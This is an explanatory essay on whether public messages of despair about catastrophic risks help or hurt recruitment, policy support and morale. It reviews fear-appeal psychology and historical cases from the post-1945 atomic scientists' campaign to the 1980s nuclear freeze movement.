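# How public messages of despair affect recruitment, policy support and morale in fields that deal with catastrophic risk

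## What a despair message is and how it could change behaviour

When people who work on catastrophic risks such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence speak to the public, they usually describe a threat and ask for action against it. Sometimes an expert says instead that the catastrophe is almost certain and that people can do little about it. Such a statement could drive away the recruits, supporters and colleagues a field depends on, or it could prompt complacent people to act. Psychologists have studied a related question since the early 1950s, mostly by testing whether frightening messages persuade people to brush their teeth, give up smoking or get vaccinated.

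A *despair message* is a public statement that a catastrophe is certain or nearly certain and that action can do little or nothing about it. An *alarm message* is a public statement that a catastrophe is grave and likely but that people can still prevent or reduce it. An invented example of an alarm message is "An engineered virus will probably escape within twenty years and kill a hundred million people, unless governments start inspecting the laboratories that handle such viruses." The despair version is "An engineered virus will escape within twenty years and kill a hundred million people, and no inspections will stop it." Both give the same death toll and time frame, and either could frighten a reader, but only the despair message tells the reader that there is nothing to do.

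Someone who accepts a despair message has reason for *fatalism*, the belief that one's own actions, or everyone's, will not change the outcome. In the climate debate, the view that it is too late to prevent collapse is called *doomism*. Nearly all the experiments below tested alarm messages, so their results may not apply to despair messages.

### Severity, likelihood, timing and efficacy

A warning can vary in how bad the outcome is, how likely it is, how soon it will come and whether action helps. Chu (1966), in *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, varied all four in a talk about roundworms given to 1,204 schoolchildren in eighteen experimental and two control groups. Chu then counted how many wanted to take a drug against the worms. More children did when the talk described a greater loss, a more likely loss or a more effective drug. The effect of timing was unclear, and Chu left it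 for further study.

Likelihood and efficacy are easy to confuse because "it will happen" can mean "it will happen if we carry on like this" or "it will happen whatever we do". The psychologist Ronald Rogers, whose protection motivation theory dates from 1975, used the first sense, the probability of the event if nobody changes their behaviour. A high probability in this sense makes a message despairing only if the message also implies that acting would barely reduce it. Suppose the alarm message puts the chance of an escape at 60 per cent without inspections and 10 per cent with them. Inspections then remove 50 percentage points of risk. If the despair message puts the two figures at 99 and 98 per cent, inspections remove one point. But if the chance is 99 per cent without inspections and still 10 per cent with them, inspections remove 89 points, which makes them more valuable than in the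 alarm message.

This is why a bare *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, does not show how much difference action would make. Someone who gives a figure of 90 per cent could be assuming that nobody acts or that everybody does. A reader of the virus example could also object that one percentage point of a hundred million deaths is still a million lives, which is enough to justify devoting a career to the problem. So we cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether despair messages make people give up.

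Audiences may also not judge the four things separately. Kenneth Higbee suggested in 1970 that as fear rises, people judge the outcome to be worse but also less likely. Sandman and Valenti, in *Scared stiff* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1986), suspected that people go numb mainly when a risk is too horrible to think about, and that they act more readily on a smaller but probable harm. Their example was drink-driving campaigns, which seemed to work better when they threatened drivers with losing their licence than with losing their life. They called the evidence scanty. If they were right, messages about human extinction are less likely to prompt action, even when they offer a remedy.

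### From mild fear to strong fear

Research on the *fear appeal*, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, more or less began with an experiment on dental hygiene. Janis and Feshbach (*Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, 1953) recruited 200 high-school students in Connecticut and prepared three versions of a fifteen-minute illustrated lecture. All three gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate one described these dangers in a factual tone, and the minimal one rarely mentioned them. A control group heard a lecture about the human eye.

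A week later, the students who had heard the minimal version had followed the advice most. The strong version had produced no significant change in dental practices. The minimal group was also the least swayed when the experimenters presented an argument against the lecture. Janis and Feshbach concluded that a strong appeal backfires when it creates tension that its reassurances do not relieve, because the audience then has a motive to ignore the threat or play it down.

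According to Sandman and Valenti, textbooks well into the 1970s cited this study as the main evidence for an inverted U, in which moderate fear persuades more than either extreme. That reading is odd, because the mildest lecture in the experiment was the most persuasive. Other studies were already contradicting the inverted U. *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals* describes a much-quoted study by Howard Leventhal and colleagues, in which a high-fear message persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots than a moderate one did. By the mid-1980s, two reviews of the whole literature had found a linear relationship, with stronger fear appeals producing more change in attitudes and behaviour.

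The straight line needs some qualification because it comes from comparing different people who saw different messages. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite newer studies that followed the same person as fear rose and fell and did find the inverted U. The messages were also less frightening than their labels suggest. Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, pooled 40 studies with 7,016 participants and found a correlation of only .36 between the fear experimenters put into a message and the fear the audience reported. Sandman and Valenti added that the typical audience in these studies cared little to begin with. For ethical and practical reasons, almost nobody had tested fear appeals on people who were already terrified, or who had gone into what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called *psychic numbing*,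 shutting off feeling about a threat too terrible to face.

The 1953 result can also be read in a way that matters more for despair than the shape of the curve. Kenneth Beck and Arthur Frankel argued in 1981 that when a strong appeal fails, it fails because the threat looks uncontrollable. On their account, fear does no damage by itself, and people respond to "a real, but controllable threat".

### Witte's extended parallel process model

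In 1970, Leventhal proposed that a frightening message starts two processes, one aimed at the danger and the other at the fear. Critics complained that nobody could test this, because Leventhal never specified when each process takes over. The communication researcher Kim Witte did so in 1992 with the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Health researchers still use the model. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 paper on students and the HPV vaccine, builds on it.

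According to Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely they are to suffer it. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there and do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, American authorities urged 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but most people ignored the advice because they did not feel at risk.

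If the threat does seem serious, the person becomes afraid and judges efficacy, which has two parts. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended action would work if carried out, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry it out. When a message addresses neither, people rely on their experience and existing beliefs.

While people judge their efficacy to be greater than the threat, they deal with the danger by changing their attitudes, forming intentions and acting. Once they judge the threat to be greater, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or dismissing the message as manipulation. Witte calls the point where this switch happens the critical point. A person with high efficacy never reaches it, so more threat produces more action. Someone with moderate efficacy does more as the threat grows, then fairly suddenly gives up. Someone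 with low efficacy reaches the critical point at once. Witte illustrates this last case with an inner monologue about skin cancer that ends with "it's too late for me".

A despair message closely fits this last case. It presents the threat as extreme and says that nothing people do will avert it. The model therefore predicts avoidance and denial, with more of both as the message gets more frightening.

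The model has a weakness, however, when the danger is political. Its standard cases are products such as sunscreen and condoms, which protect the person who uses them. Nobody can avert a nuclear war alone, so the belief that matters there is *collective efficacy*, the belief that a group acting together can change the outcome. The model has no separate place for this belief. Witte, discussing people who live next to a nuclear reactor, lists their angry protests, along with denial, among the ways of managing fear. An antinuclear organiser would consider protest the right response to the danger. When a study of a catastrophic risk reports "fear control", it is worth checking which behaviour the researchers included in that category.

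### What the meta-analyses found on efficacy

A meta-analysis pools many experiments into one average effect. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At a *d* of 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw the stronger fear message would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect.

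*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages changed behaviour most. A shortened French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (2004), gives the correlations. Raising efficacy in the message correlated with persuasion at .13 to .18, slightly more than raising the threat did (.11 to .17). Stronger fear appeals correlated with both more defensive reactions (.20) and more behaviour change (.15), and people were more defensive when the efficacy message was weaker. These results fit the model, but the model also implies that threat and efficacy interact, so that a high threat becomes useless or harmful when efficacy is low. The analysis found no significant interaction, and high threat with low efficacy still persuaded people more than low threat with low efficacy. Witte and Allen suggested, perhaps rightly, that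 they had too few studies to detect the interaction.

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined studies of fear appeals covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. The average effect of fear appeals on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29. The effect averaged 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one. Raising fear from moderate to high made no difference on average (-0.05, from 21 samples). They found no condition under which fear appeals backfired, and they rejected the idea that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement does harm.

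Those are averages, and results vary widely between individual experiments. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' recalculation of the roundworm study, the gain from a more frightening talk was 0.36 when the talk rated the drug poorly and 1.71 when it rated the drug highly, roughly as Witte's model predicts. But high fear also beat moderate fear by more than a standard deviation when the talk rated the drug poorly, which contradicts the model. In an experiment on getting people with bulimia to seek help, the fear message worked very well when it said seeking help would be easy (1.40) and backfired when it said it would be hard (-0.60), though each figure is based on only 22 people.

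The larger problem is that leaving out an efficacy statement differs from denying that action works, and a despair message denies it. Bigsby and Albarracín are the ones who separated the two, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Their averages for response efficacy, measured against milder messages or none, look like this:

| What the fear message told people about the recommended action | Comparisons | Average effect (*d*) |
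|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing | 60 | 0.18 |
| It does not work, or may not | 17 | 0.23 |

Only the messages in the top row had an effect significantly different from that of silence. The bottom row is weak evidence that telling people an action may fail does no harm. Bigsby and Albarracín declined to draw a conclusion from so few comparisons, and noted that researchers seldom run such experiments because they consider it unethical to lower people's confidence in protecting themselves. The messages in that row were also much milder than telling people that nothing will save them. One reminded readers that HIV infection is possible even with a condom. The subject matters too. Across eleven comparisons on environmental topics, fear appeals of any kind had an average effect of 0.06, which is close to zero.

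Some specialists think the literature as a whole overstates how well fear works. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six earlier meta-analyses, concludes that information about how to cope promotes protective action more than threatening information does. The argument resumed in 2018, when Gerjo Kok and colleagues called belief in fear appeals false. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on their article. Both sides agree that telling people what works helps, but they disagree about whether fear adds much.

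### Outcomes that can move in opposite directions

"Does it work?" has no single answer, because a message about catastrophe can affect at least five things:

- attention, meaning whether people notice the message, read it and pass it on;
- policy support, meaning whether they back laws, treaties or spending;
- *costly action*, behaviour that takes time, money or effort, as opposed to a stated opinion or a shared post;
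- *field entry*, the decision to study for, apply to or take up work on a risk;
- morale, the spirits and staying power of people already in the field.

Fear can hold people's attention without changing their behaviour. In the first experiment, the students who heard Janis and Feshbach's strong lecture rated it the most interesting of the three and disliked it the most, but did not change how they cleaned their teeth. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, also finds that fear affects what people attend to and think more than what they intend or do. Only one of the 54 studies measured behaviour. It was another study of tetanus shots, and this time fear made no difference to uptake.

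Respondents can express support for a policy without effort or faith in themselves. Someone who feels personally helpless about the virus may favour inspections more strongly for that reason, provided they think inspections would work. Demanding personal action requires both effort and faith in oneself. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were about twice as effective when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended a repeated one (0.21), and a career requires more sustained effort than most behaviours.

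Very few people enter these fields, so a message's effect on recruitment can differ from its average effect on the public. Suppose a speech reaches a million people, mildly discourages most of them and leads fifty to go into research. A survey would show a small negative effect, but fifty recruits would be a large gain for a field of a few hundred specialists. A message can also raise average concern while deterring the few students who were about to apply. Experts who address the public are also heard by their colleagues, and a forecast that motivates a newcomer may demoralise someone who has worked on the problem for ten years.

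### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign messages to participants at random, so any later difference between the groups must come from the message or from chance, and statistics can estimate the role of chance. No other method isolates the effect of a single sentence such as "it is too late". But these experiments are artificial, because participants have to read a message that they might skip at home. Most samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection consisted of university students. Researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in about four in five samples, and after more than two weeks in only about one in nine. Such experiments can detect a change in mood, opinion or intention, or a small donation, but not whether a message affects who enters a profession.

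In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask the public the same questions before and after a real event, such as the release of a film, a book or an open letter. This measures responses to a message as people encountered it, along with the surrounding news coverage and arguments, but it cannot separate the message's effect from the effects of other events that month. Surveying the same people each time works better than drawing a fresh sample, because researchers can compare those who saw a film with those who did not. However, people who chose to watch a film about nuclear war probably already differed from those who did not.

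Historical cases cover careers, organisations, laws and effects that take decades to appear, all of which the other methods miss. They can show that something is possible, such as a movement growing while its leaders predicted disaster, and letters or memoirs can reveal what people thought moved them. But they lack a comparison, because nobody knows how the same movement would have fared with a calmer message. The record is also skewed, because activists who got involved because of a frightening speech tend to mention it, while people who heard the same speech and never came back leave little trace.

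## The atomic scientists' fear campaign after 1945

In the autumn of 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, set out to frighten the public about it. They expected an arms race and thought the United States could not make itself safe by competing in it. Any industrial nation could work out how to build a bomb, so the Americans could not keep the method secret for long. And because one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city, no defence would stop enough aircraft to keep cities safe.

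Scientists at laboratories and universities formed groups that joined together as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Its first chairman, William Higinbotham, worried that it would fall apart as members returned to their old universities, so he opened membership to all scientists in an expanded Federation of American Scientists. Ivan Oelrich's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), published by the federation, describes this change. According to Adam Briggle's encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*, roughly 3,000 scientists took part in the wider movement. They were a minority of the profession, but about 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project scientists supported the federation's aims.

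The federation wanted civilians rather than the army to run atomic energy at home, and it also wanted international control. In 1946 the scientists rallied behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, under which an international authority would have run the mines and plants that could supply bomb material, so that no country could build bombs in secret.

The atomic scientists used fear deliberately. In *Fallout*, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) quotes a Manhattan Project veteran who thought in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" would rally the public. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker: "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background." The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio station broadcast an account of an imaginary attack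 on the city that left the dead unburied. These examples come from "A Historical View of Scare Tactics", an essay Boyer first published in 1986, when antinuclear activists were again describing nuclear war to terrified audiences.

The federation's first book, *One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946), was a one-dollar paperback that sold 100,000 copies. It collected essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others. According to Time's review, *World War III Preview*, the book warned that one bomb above Manhattan would kill 300,000 people and that most industrial nations could start making bombs in about five years. It also warned that saboteurs could hide the equivalent of twenty thousand tons of TNT under the counter of a sweet shop, and that only a police state could hope to find it. The book also proposed a remedy, a world government strong enough to prevent war,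 and the physicist Leo Szilard argued that international inspectors could stop countries from making bombs.

The scientists tried to alarm people, but they also presented a choice between international control and ruin. Boyer found that their speeches, articles and broadcasts invariably ended with a call to support such control. Their message still came close to despair in one respect, because they told people that no shelter or defence would protect them and offered only a remedy that depended on governments, including the Soviet one. Ordinary Americans could write to their congressmen, and many thousands wrote letters or studied the plan, but they could not carry out the remedy themselves.

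### Public opinion and the fate of the proposals

Researchers surveyed the American public in June and August 1946, before and after the navy tested atomic bombs at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Eberhart (1947) reported that 98 per cent of people had heard of the bomb and hardly anyone doubted its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter said they were worried.

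Only one in seven of the unworried said they were calm because the bomb posed no threat to the country. Most said that there was no point worrying about something they could not help, that they were too busy, or that the problem belonged to someone else. "I let the government worry about it," one person said. Some of these answers are fatalistic, but we cannot tell whether the scientists' campaign caused the fatalism, because no earlier survey shows whether people had felt less helpless before it. Eberhart thought that most would have said much the same about any issue remote from their daily lives, and a third could not say, even vaguely, what the United Nations was for.

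People who knew of the United Nations overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreign countries. Many expected other countries to have the bomb soon anyway, but did not connect this with their objection to sharing the secret. Only a quarter of the public accepted the claim that no defence was possible, while more than a third trusted American science to find one in time. Some people found the bomb's horror reassuring because they thought no government would dare to start a war while such a weapon existed.

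The scientists did better in Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* credits the federation with an instrumental part in it. Briggle finds the federation's influence hard to assess, and Boyer thinks the act created only "the appearance of civilian control". Still, of the scientists' demands, civilian control most resembled the recommendations in successful fear appeals, because it was a single definite step that Congress could take without Soviet agreement.

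International control needed Soviet consent. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a stiffer version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to the United Nations, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and rejected the American terms. The talks had deadlocked well before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In January 1950, President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb.

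Many of the campaigners had left politics by then. Boyer dates their withdrawal from 1947 and attributes it to exhaustion from endless speaking and writing, and to the failure of international control. This was a loss of morale, but Boyer does not suggest that the scientists' own warnings had made them hopeless. The Federation of American Scientists had still grown to nearly 2,500 members by 1948, though its priorities changed. Its *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1950) led in January with the campaign for a national science foundation and in September, when American troops were in Korea, with the mobilisation of scientists and atomic defence.

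### Did the fear feed the arms race?

Several people had warned that the campaign would go wrong, though they disagreed about how. The critic Lewis Mumford expected audiences to stop listening: "The louder they shout to us, the more inaudible their voices become." David Lilienthal, by 1947 the chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, worried about hysteria and called fear "an unreliable ally". Bohr wanted the scientists to talk more about what nations could gain by cooperating.

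Boyer makes the more serious charge that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood "were rooted in the very terror" that the scientists had cultivated. By his account, the scientists hoped that frightened Americans would demand an end to atomic weapons, but as the Cold War set in, most Americans concluded that they would be safe only if they had more and bigger bombs than anyone else. The strongest support for this comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, a leading campaigner and the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who wrote in January 1951 that the campaign had been worse than a failure. He thought it had left the public "half-educated", aware of the bomb's power but not of the case for diplomacy, and had encouraged the reliance on atomic weapons that the scientists wanted to prevent.

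An undated radio script by Holles, of the Chicago station WBBM, offers some further support for this. It describes the city's atomic scientists as frightened by talk of a "preventative" atomic war against Russia. People who talked that way had clearly accepted that the bomb was terrible, but they took this as a reason to start a war.

But most Americans approved of the bomb before the campaign began. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2020) cites Gallup polls from 1945 in which 85 per cent approved of using it on Japanese cities and, some weeks later, 69 per cent called its development a good thing. Eberhart found that by the summer of 1946 distrust of Russia was very widespread, although only a quarter of people admitted to worrying about the bomb. If fear of the bomb was producing the hostility, people who worried about the bomb should have been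 more hostile than those who didn't. Eberhart did not report that comparison, which would have been the most direct test of Boyer's claim.

Rabinowitch also complained of a clamour to use atomic weapons in Korea. In a Gallup poll in August 1950, when the war was going badly, 60 per cent said the United States should not use the bomb and 12 per cent had no opinion, leaving 28 per cent in favour. This is stronger evidence against a general frenzy than against Boyer's point about the build-up, because people could oppose using the bomb and still want a large stockpile. Others at the time thought fear was pushing the public the opposite way. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that when Szilard and others warned in 1950 about radiation from hydrogen bombs, some critics accused them of helping to frighten Americans into "dangerous concessions to Russia".

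The rival explanation is that the Cold War would have defeated international control whatever the scientists said. This seems right for the control plan itself, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and no change in American opinion could have made the Soviet government accept inspectors. Boyer concedes that Soviet policy and anticommunist hysteria in America contributed to the scientists' loss of influence. The Soviet test of 1949 also gave many Americans reason enough to want a bigger bomb, and Boyer does not show that they would have wanted it less if the scientists had kept quiet.

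A weaker version of the argument can still be defended. The scientists described the threat vividly but proposed a remedy that few people understood or trusted. The government had another remedy, building more bombs, which the country already knew how to do. In Witte's terms, people who preferred the government's remedy were dealing with the danger in the way that seemed more likely to work, rather than avoiding their fear or denying the danger.

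The scientists had also given them little help with the obvious objection that Russia would cheat. Oelrich notes that no contributor to *One World or None* foresaw the division of the world into two hostile camps, despite early signs of it. Other academics were already looking at the problem. *Atomic Power and World Order*, a Yale draft from February 1946 (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), gave a whole chapter to the bomb and Soviet–American relations.

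### Why attention faded after 1963

Nuclear fear returned in the mid-1950s, when hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. The film *On the Beach* (1959) came close to a message of despair. In it, a nuclear war has already happened and the last survivors, in Australia, choose suicide over death from radiation. Eisenhower's civil defence director complained to the cabinet that the film produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness", while other officials worried that it would make audiences want to ban nuclear weapons outright. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, records both fears, and later events fit the second better. In May 1960 thousands of people filled Madison Square Garden to demand an end to the arms race, and in the early 1960s a new group, Women Strike for Peace, organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities. The film may have had little to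 do with these protests, but it evidently did not paralyse the movement.

The movement apparently lost its members because of good news. In September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew twenty-five in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

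Lifton's idea of psychic numbing became a popular explanation for this silence. Lifton developed it from interviews with Hiroshima survivors and then applied it to everyone who lives under the threat of nuclear war. Boyer found it suggestive but objected that it cannot explain the timing. The bomb was as terrible in 1960 as in 1970, so if its horror numbs people, it should have numbed them in both years. Boyer looked for things that had changed and found five:

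- Treaties and better relations with Moscow made the risk seem smaller.
- Testing went underground, so the weapons dropped out of sight and out of the news.
- Officials promoted nuclear power as the start of a golden age.
- Strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that the weapons existed so that nobody would use them.
- The Vietnam War and the radical student movement took over the activists' energy.

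The feeling of safety was only partly justified. The United States held more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and both superpowers kept improving their missiles. But Boyer allows that war had probably become less likely, and people seem to have responded to that likelihood rather than to the size of the arsenals. This is the first step in Witte's model, in which people who judge a threat remote stop paying attention to it without having to suppress any fear.

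The polls alone cannot settle this, because a problem can fall down a list when another one rises. In 1969, when Gallup let people name two or three problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent nuclear war. The student union folded nearly a year before the war in Vietnam escalated sharply in February 1965, which weakly suggests that relief after the treaty reduced concern first and the war then kept attention away. Numbing may also have played some part, because the fear was still easy to revive. When the power failed across the north-eastern United States one evening in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

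Many of the young campaigners stayed politically active. Todd Gitlin, who had helped lead the Harvard disarmament group Tocsin, was president of the radical organisation Students for a Democratic Society in 1963–64. Its members organised in poor neighbourhoods and later against the war in Vietnam. The group's 1963 manifesto assumed that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war and would reach the necessary agreements with Moscow.

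## The nuclear freeze campaign and The Day After

Fear of nuclear war returned around 1980. Ronald Reagan, who became president in January 1981, raised military spending, and some of his officials talked as if Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones of the Department of Defense recommended sheltering in a ditch covered with doors and earth, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it." *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

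The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Ordinary Americans could vote for a freeze, whereas they had been able to do little about international control in 1946. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York. Peter Sandman, a journalism professor who worked for the campaign, said in an interview with Jones (1984), in *Nukes, the Freeze, and Public Opinion*, that 11 million people voted for freeze proposals in referenda that year. In polls, as many as eight in ten people supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep such an agreement. A freeze resolution passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate.

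### Helen Caldicott's "bombing runs"

The campaign's most famous speaker was Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician who in 1978 revived Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons. Her standard speech, which activists called the "bombing run", described what one warhead would do to the town where she was speaking.

In *Stop the Nuclear Madness*, Caldicott (1986) described a nuclear attack to students in Marquette, Michigan, after asking them to shut their eyes and imagine that they had ten minutes left. She said the bomb would dig a hole three-quarters of a mile wide where they sat, destroy every building within six miles, and kill or fatally injure people within twenty miles. Flying glass would decapitate people, and anyone who looked at the flash from forty miles away would go blind. A firestorm would then use up the oxygen in the fallout shelters.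 Caldicott said she wanted "to shock you into reality" so that the audience would take in the rest of the talk.

Parts of the speech come close to despair. Caldicott called the planet "terminally ill" and said war could start by accident the next day. But the speech was an alarm message, because she also told the students they could prevent the war. She urged them to join a women's disarmament group, stand for Congress and write to their children that night, saying what they would do to save the children's lives. She also wanted five million people to occupy Congress until it agreed to halve nuclear arsenals by 1990 and abolish them by 2000. The broadcaster Studs Terkel stated her forecast conditionally, saying that perhaps we will be blown up within a couple of decades, "assuming we do nothing".

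Caldicott's speech evidently recruited people. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1986, Sandman and JoAnn Valenti reported that thousands of activists traced their involvement to hearing her, and that hundreds gave the speech themselves each week. Physicians for Social Responsibility grew to 23,000 doctors, according to the Brisbane Writers Festival's *Dr Helen Caldicott*, though Reagan's policies must have brought in some of them. Organisers could also give a shaken audience something to do immediately. Berinstein's *Caldicott Says Local Activism Could Counter Nuclear Threat* reports that local groups handed out freeze petitions when Caldicott spoke to an overflow crowd of 350 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 1982.

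By 1984 some of Caldicott's allies thought the speech was no longer effective. Jane Wales, executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said they knew its time was past when a listener interrupted it with "We know all that, but what can we do?" The next year Sanford Gottlieb, who ran a campaign on university campuses, warned that courses dwelling on blast, fire and radiation left many students feeling more depressed and powerless than before.

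These are organisers' impressions, and Wales's heckler does not sound numb, since someone who asks what to do has accepted the danger and wants a remedy. Not every audience had tired of the speech either. In Marquette, two years after Wales said its time had passed, Caldicott offered to leave out the bombing run but gave it after all, apparently because the students asked for it. Caldicott was more worn out than the audience, and told the students that sixteen years of campaigning had left "nothing more to give" and that it was time to retire. Like the atomic scientists of 1947, Caldicott blamed exhaustion and did not claim to have lost hope.

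### Are people numb, or do they just not think about it?

Sandman and Valenti developed the organisers' complaint into a theory that most people did nothing because they were suffering from psychic numbing. On this view, people work at not caring, and the effort uses up energy they might have put into action. Sandman and Valenti argued that apathy could no longer explain the inaction, because polls showed that Americans knew the threat was dire, and that terror couldn't explain it because inactive adults admitted to little fear.

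The polls support the claim that people knew of the danger and reported little fear, but they do not show that people were suppressing fear. People who suppress terror will report little worry, but so will people who seldom think about the subject. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies and preferred the simpler explanation, that people seldom thought about nuclear war. Most people expected to die if one came, but they thought it fairly unlikely. Respondents to a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of one in their lifetimes at about a third. Most people also thought they could do nothing about it, and most Americans do little in politics beyond voting.

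Fiske compared the public to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying, believed nothing would change the odds, and carried on with normal life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial. Fiske also suspected that researchers who worried about nuclear war were too ready to assume everyone else secretly worried too.

Sandman did have one piece of evidence for denial. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, residents who felt unable to move away were more likely to think that reopening the plant would be safe. Sandman took this to show that powerless people try not to see a danger. He may be right, but residents tied to the area by a job or a mortgage could also have had more to gain from the plant.

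Sandman and Valenti concluded that because the public was numb, frightening people further would make things worse. They compared the numbed public to a person in a burning house who denies the fire. Pictures of burns might persuade a calm householder to buy a smoke alarm, but they would only push this person deeper into denial. The closest experimental support came from studies in which mild appeals worked as well on anxious audiences as strong ones, and sometimes better.

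They had no experiments on numb people to go on, so they called their claim a "wager". They bet that a frightening speech would stir committed activists to new efforts and make the apathetic pay attention, but would push terrified or numb people further into terror or numbness. If so, speakers would have trouble noticing the harm, because the people who thanked them afterwards would be those the speech had helped. The claim is also hard to disprove, because a listener who does nothing after the speech could be numb, but could equally have never been very interested.

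### Anger, love, hope and action

As an alternative to terror, Sandman and Valenti recommended anger, love, hope and action. The evidence for these varied:

- Anger directs attention outwards and can make fear bearable. Jerome Frank and Earl Nash had found intense anger and fear among peace activists in the early 1960s, but a study of activists cannot show that anger turns other people into activists.
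- Love gives people someone to protect. In an experiment from the early 1960s on support for community fallout shelters, threats to the listener's family persuaded people more than threats to the listener.
- Hope had the most support. A review by Stephen Sutton had found that people are more inclined to act on a remedy they think effective, however frightened they are.
- Action can come before conviction. People who had signed a petition were more likely to read the leaflet that came with it, according to those who collected signatures. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts this, because people look for reasons to justify what they have already done.

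They therefore advised organisers to offer newcomers an easy, public first step that felt effective. They also warned against making newcomers feel that they knew or cared too little. A freeze petition fit this advice well. Caldicott's demand that people give up their careers to save the earth did not, though it may have suited listeners who were already committed.

Sandman told Jones it was a "hunch" that activists differ from other people mainly in their sense of efficacy, and said the theory's ideas as a whole were "still only speculations". A survey had already tested the hunch.

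### What activists believed about the danger

Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw published that survey in 1983. They compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who stocked food or built shelters, and with the general public in the Chicago area. The activists thought nuclear war more likely than the public did, worried about it more, and were more convinced that people could prevent it. They blamed governments for the danger but thought citizens had a duty to work against it.

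The survivalists also considered war fairly likely, but they put it down to historical forces that nobody could stop, and they expected to live through it. They did not report much worry. The pattern below follows Fiske's account of the survey, with the public's views filled in from the other polls Fiske reviewed:

| Group | Is nuclear war likely? | Can citizens prevent it? | Would I survive it? |
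|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | More likely than the public thinks | Yes | No |
| Survivalists | Fairly likely | No | Yes |
| General public | Fairly unlikely | No | No |

Each active group thought its actions were worthwhile. Someone who accepted a despair message would believe that nuclear war was likely and could be neither prevented nor survived, and neither active group held all three beliefs. The survey also shows that people can think the danger is high and still be activists.

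A survey taken at one time cannot show whether believing that nuclear war could be prevented made people activists. Activism may have produced the belief, as Sandman and Valenti would expect, or temperament may have produced both. The activists felt more in control of their lives generally, and a speech is unlikely to change that. The finding that activists thought war more likely also has less support than the finding that they were more confident of preventing it. Several other studies found the same confidence, but Fiske's own earlier survey did not find the higher estimate of danger.

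Researchers in Colorado described a group they called altruistic fatalists, who thought that war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it. These people still believed they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime, and they reported little anxiety. But their fatalism gave them no reason to campaign for a freeze.

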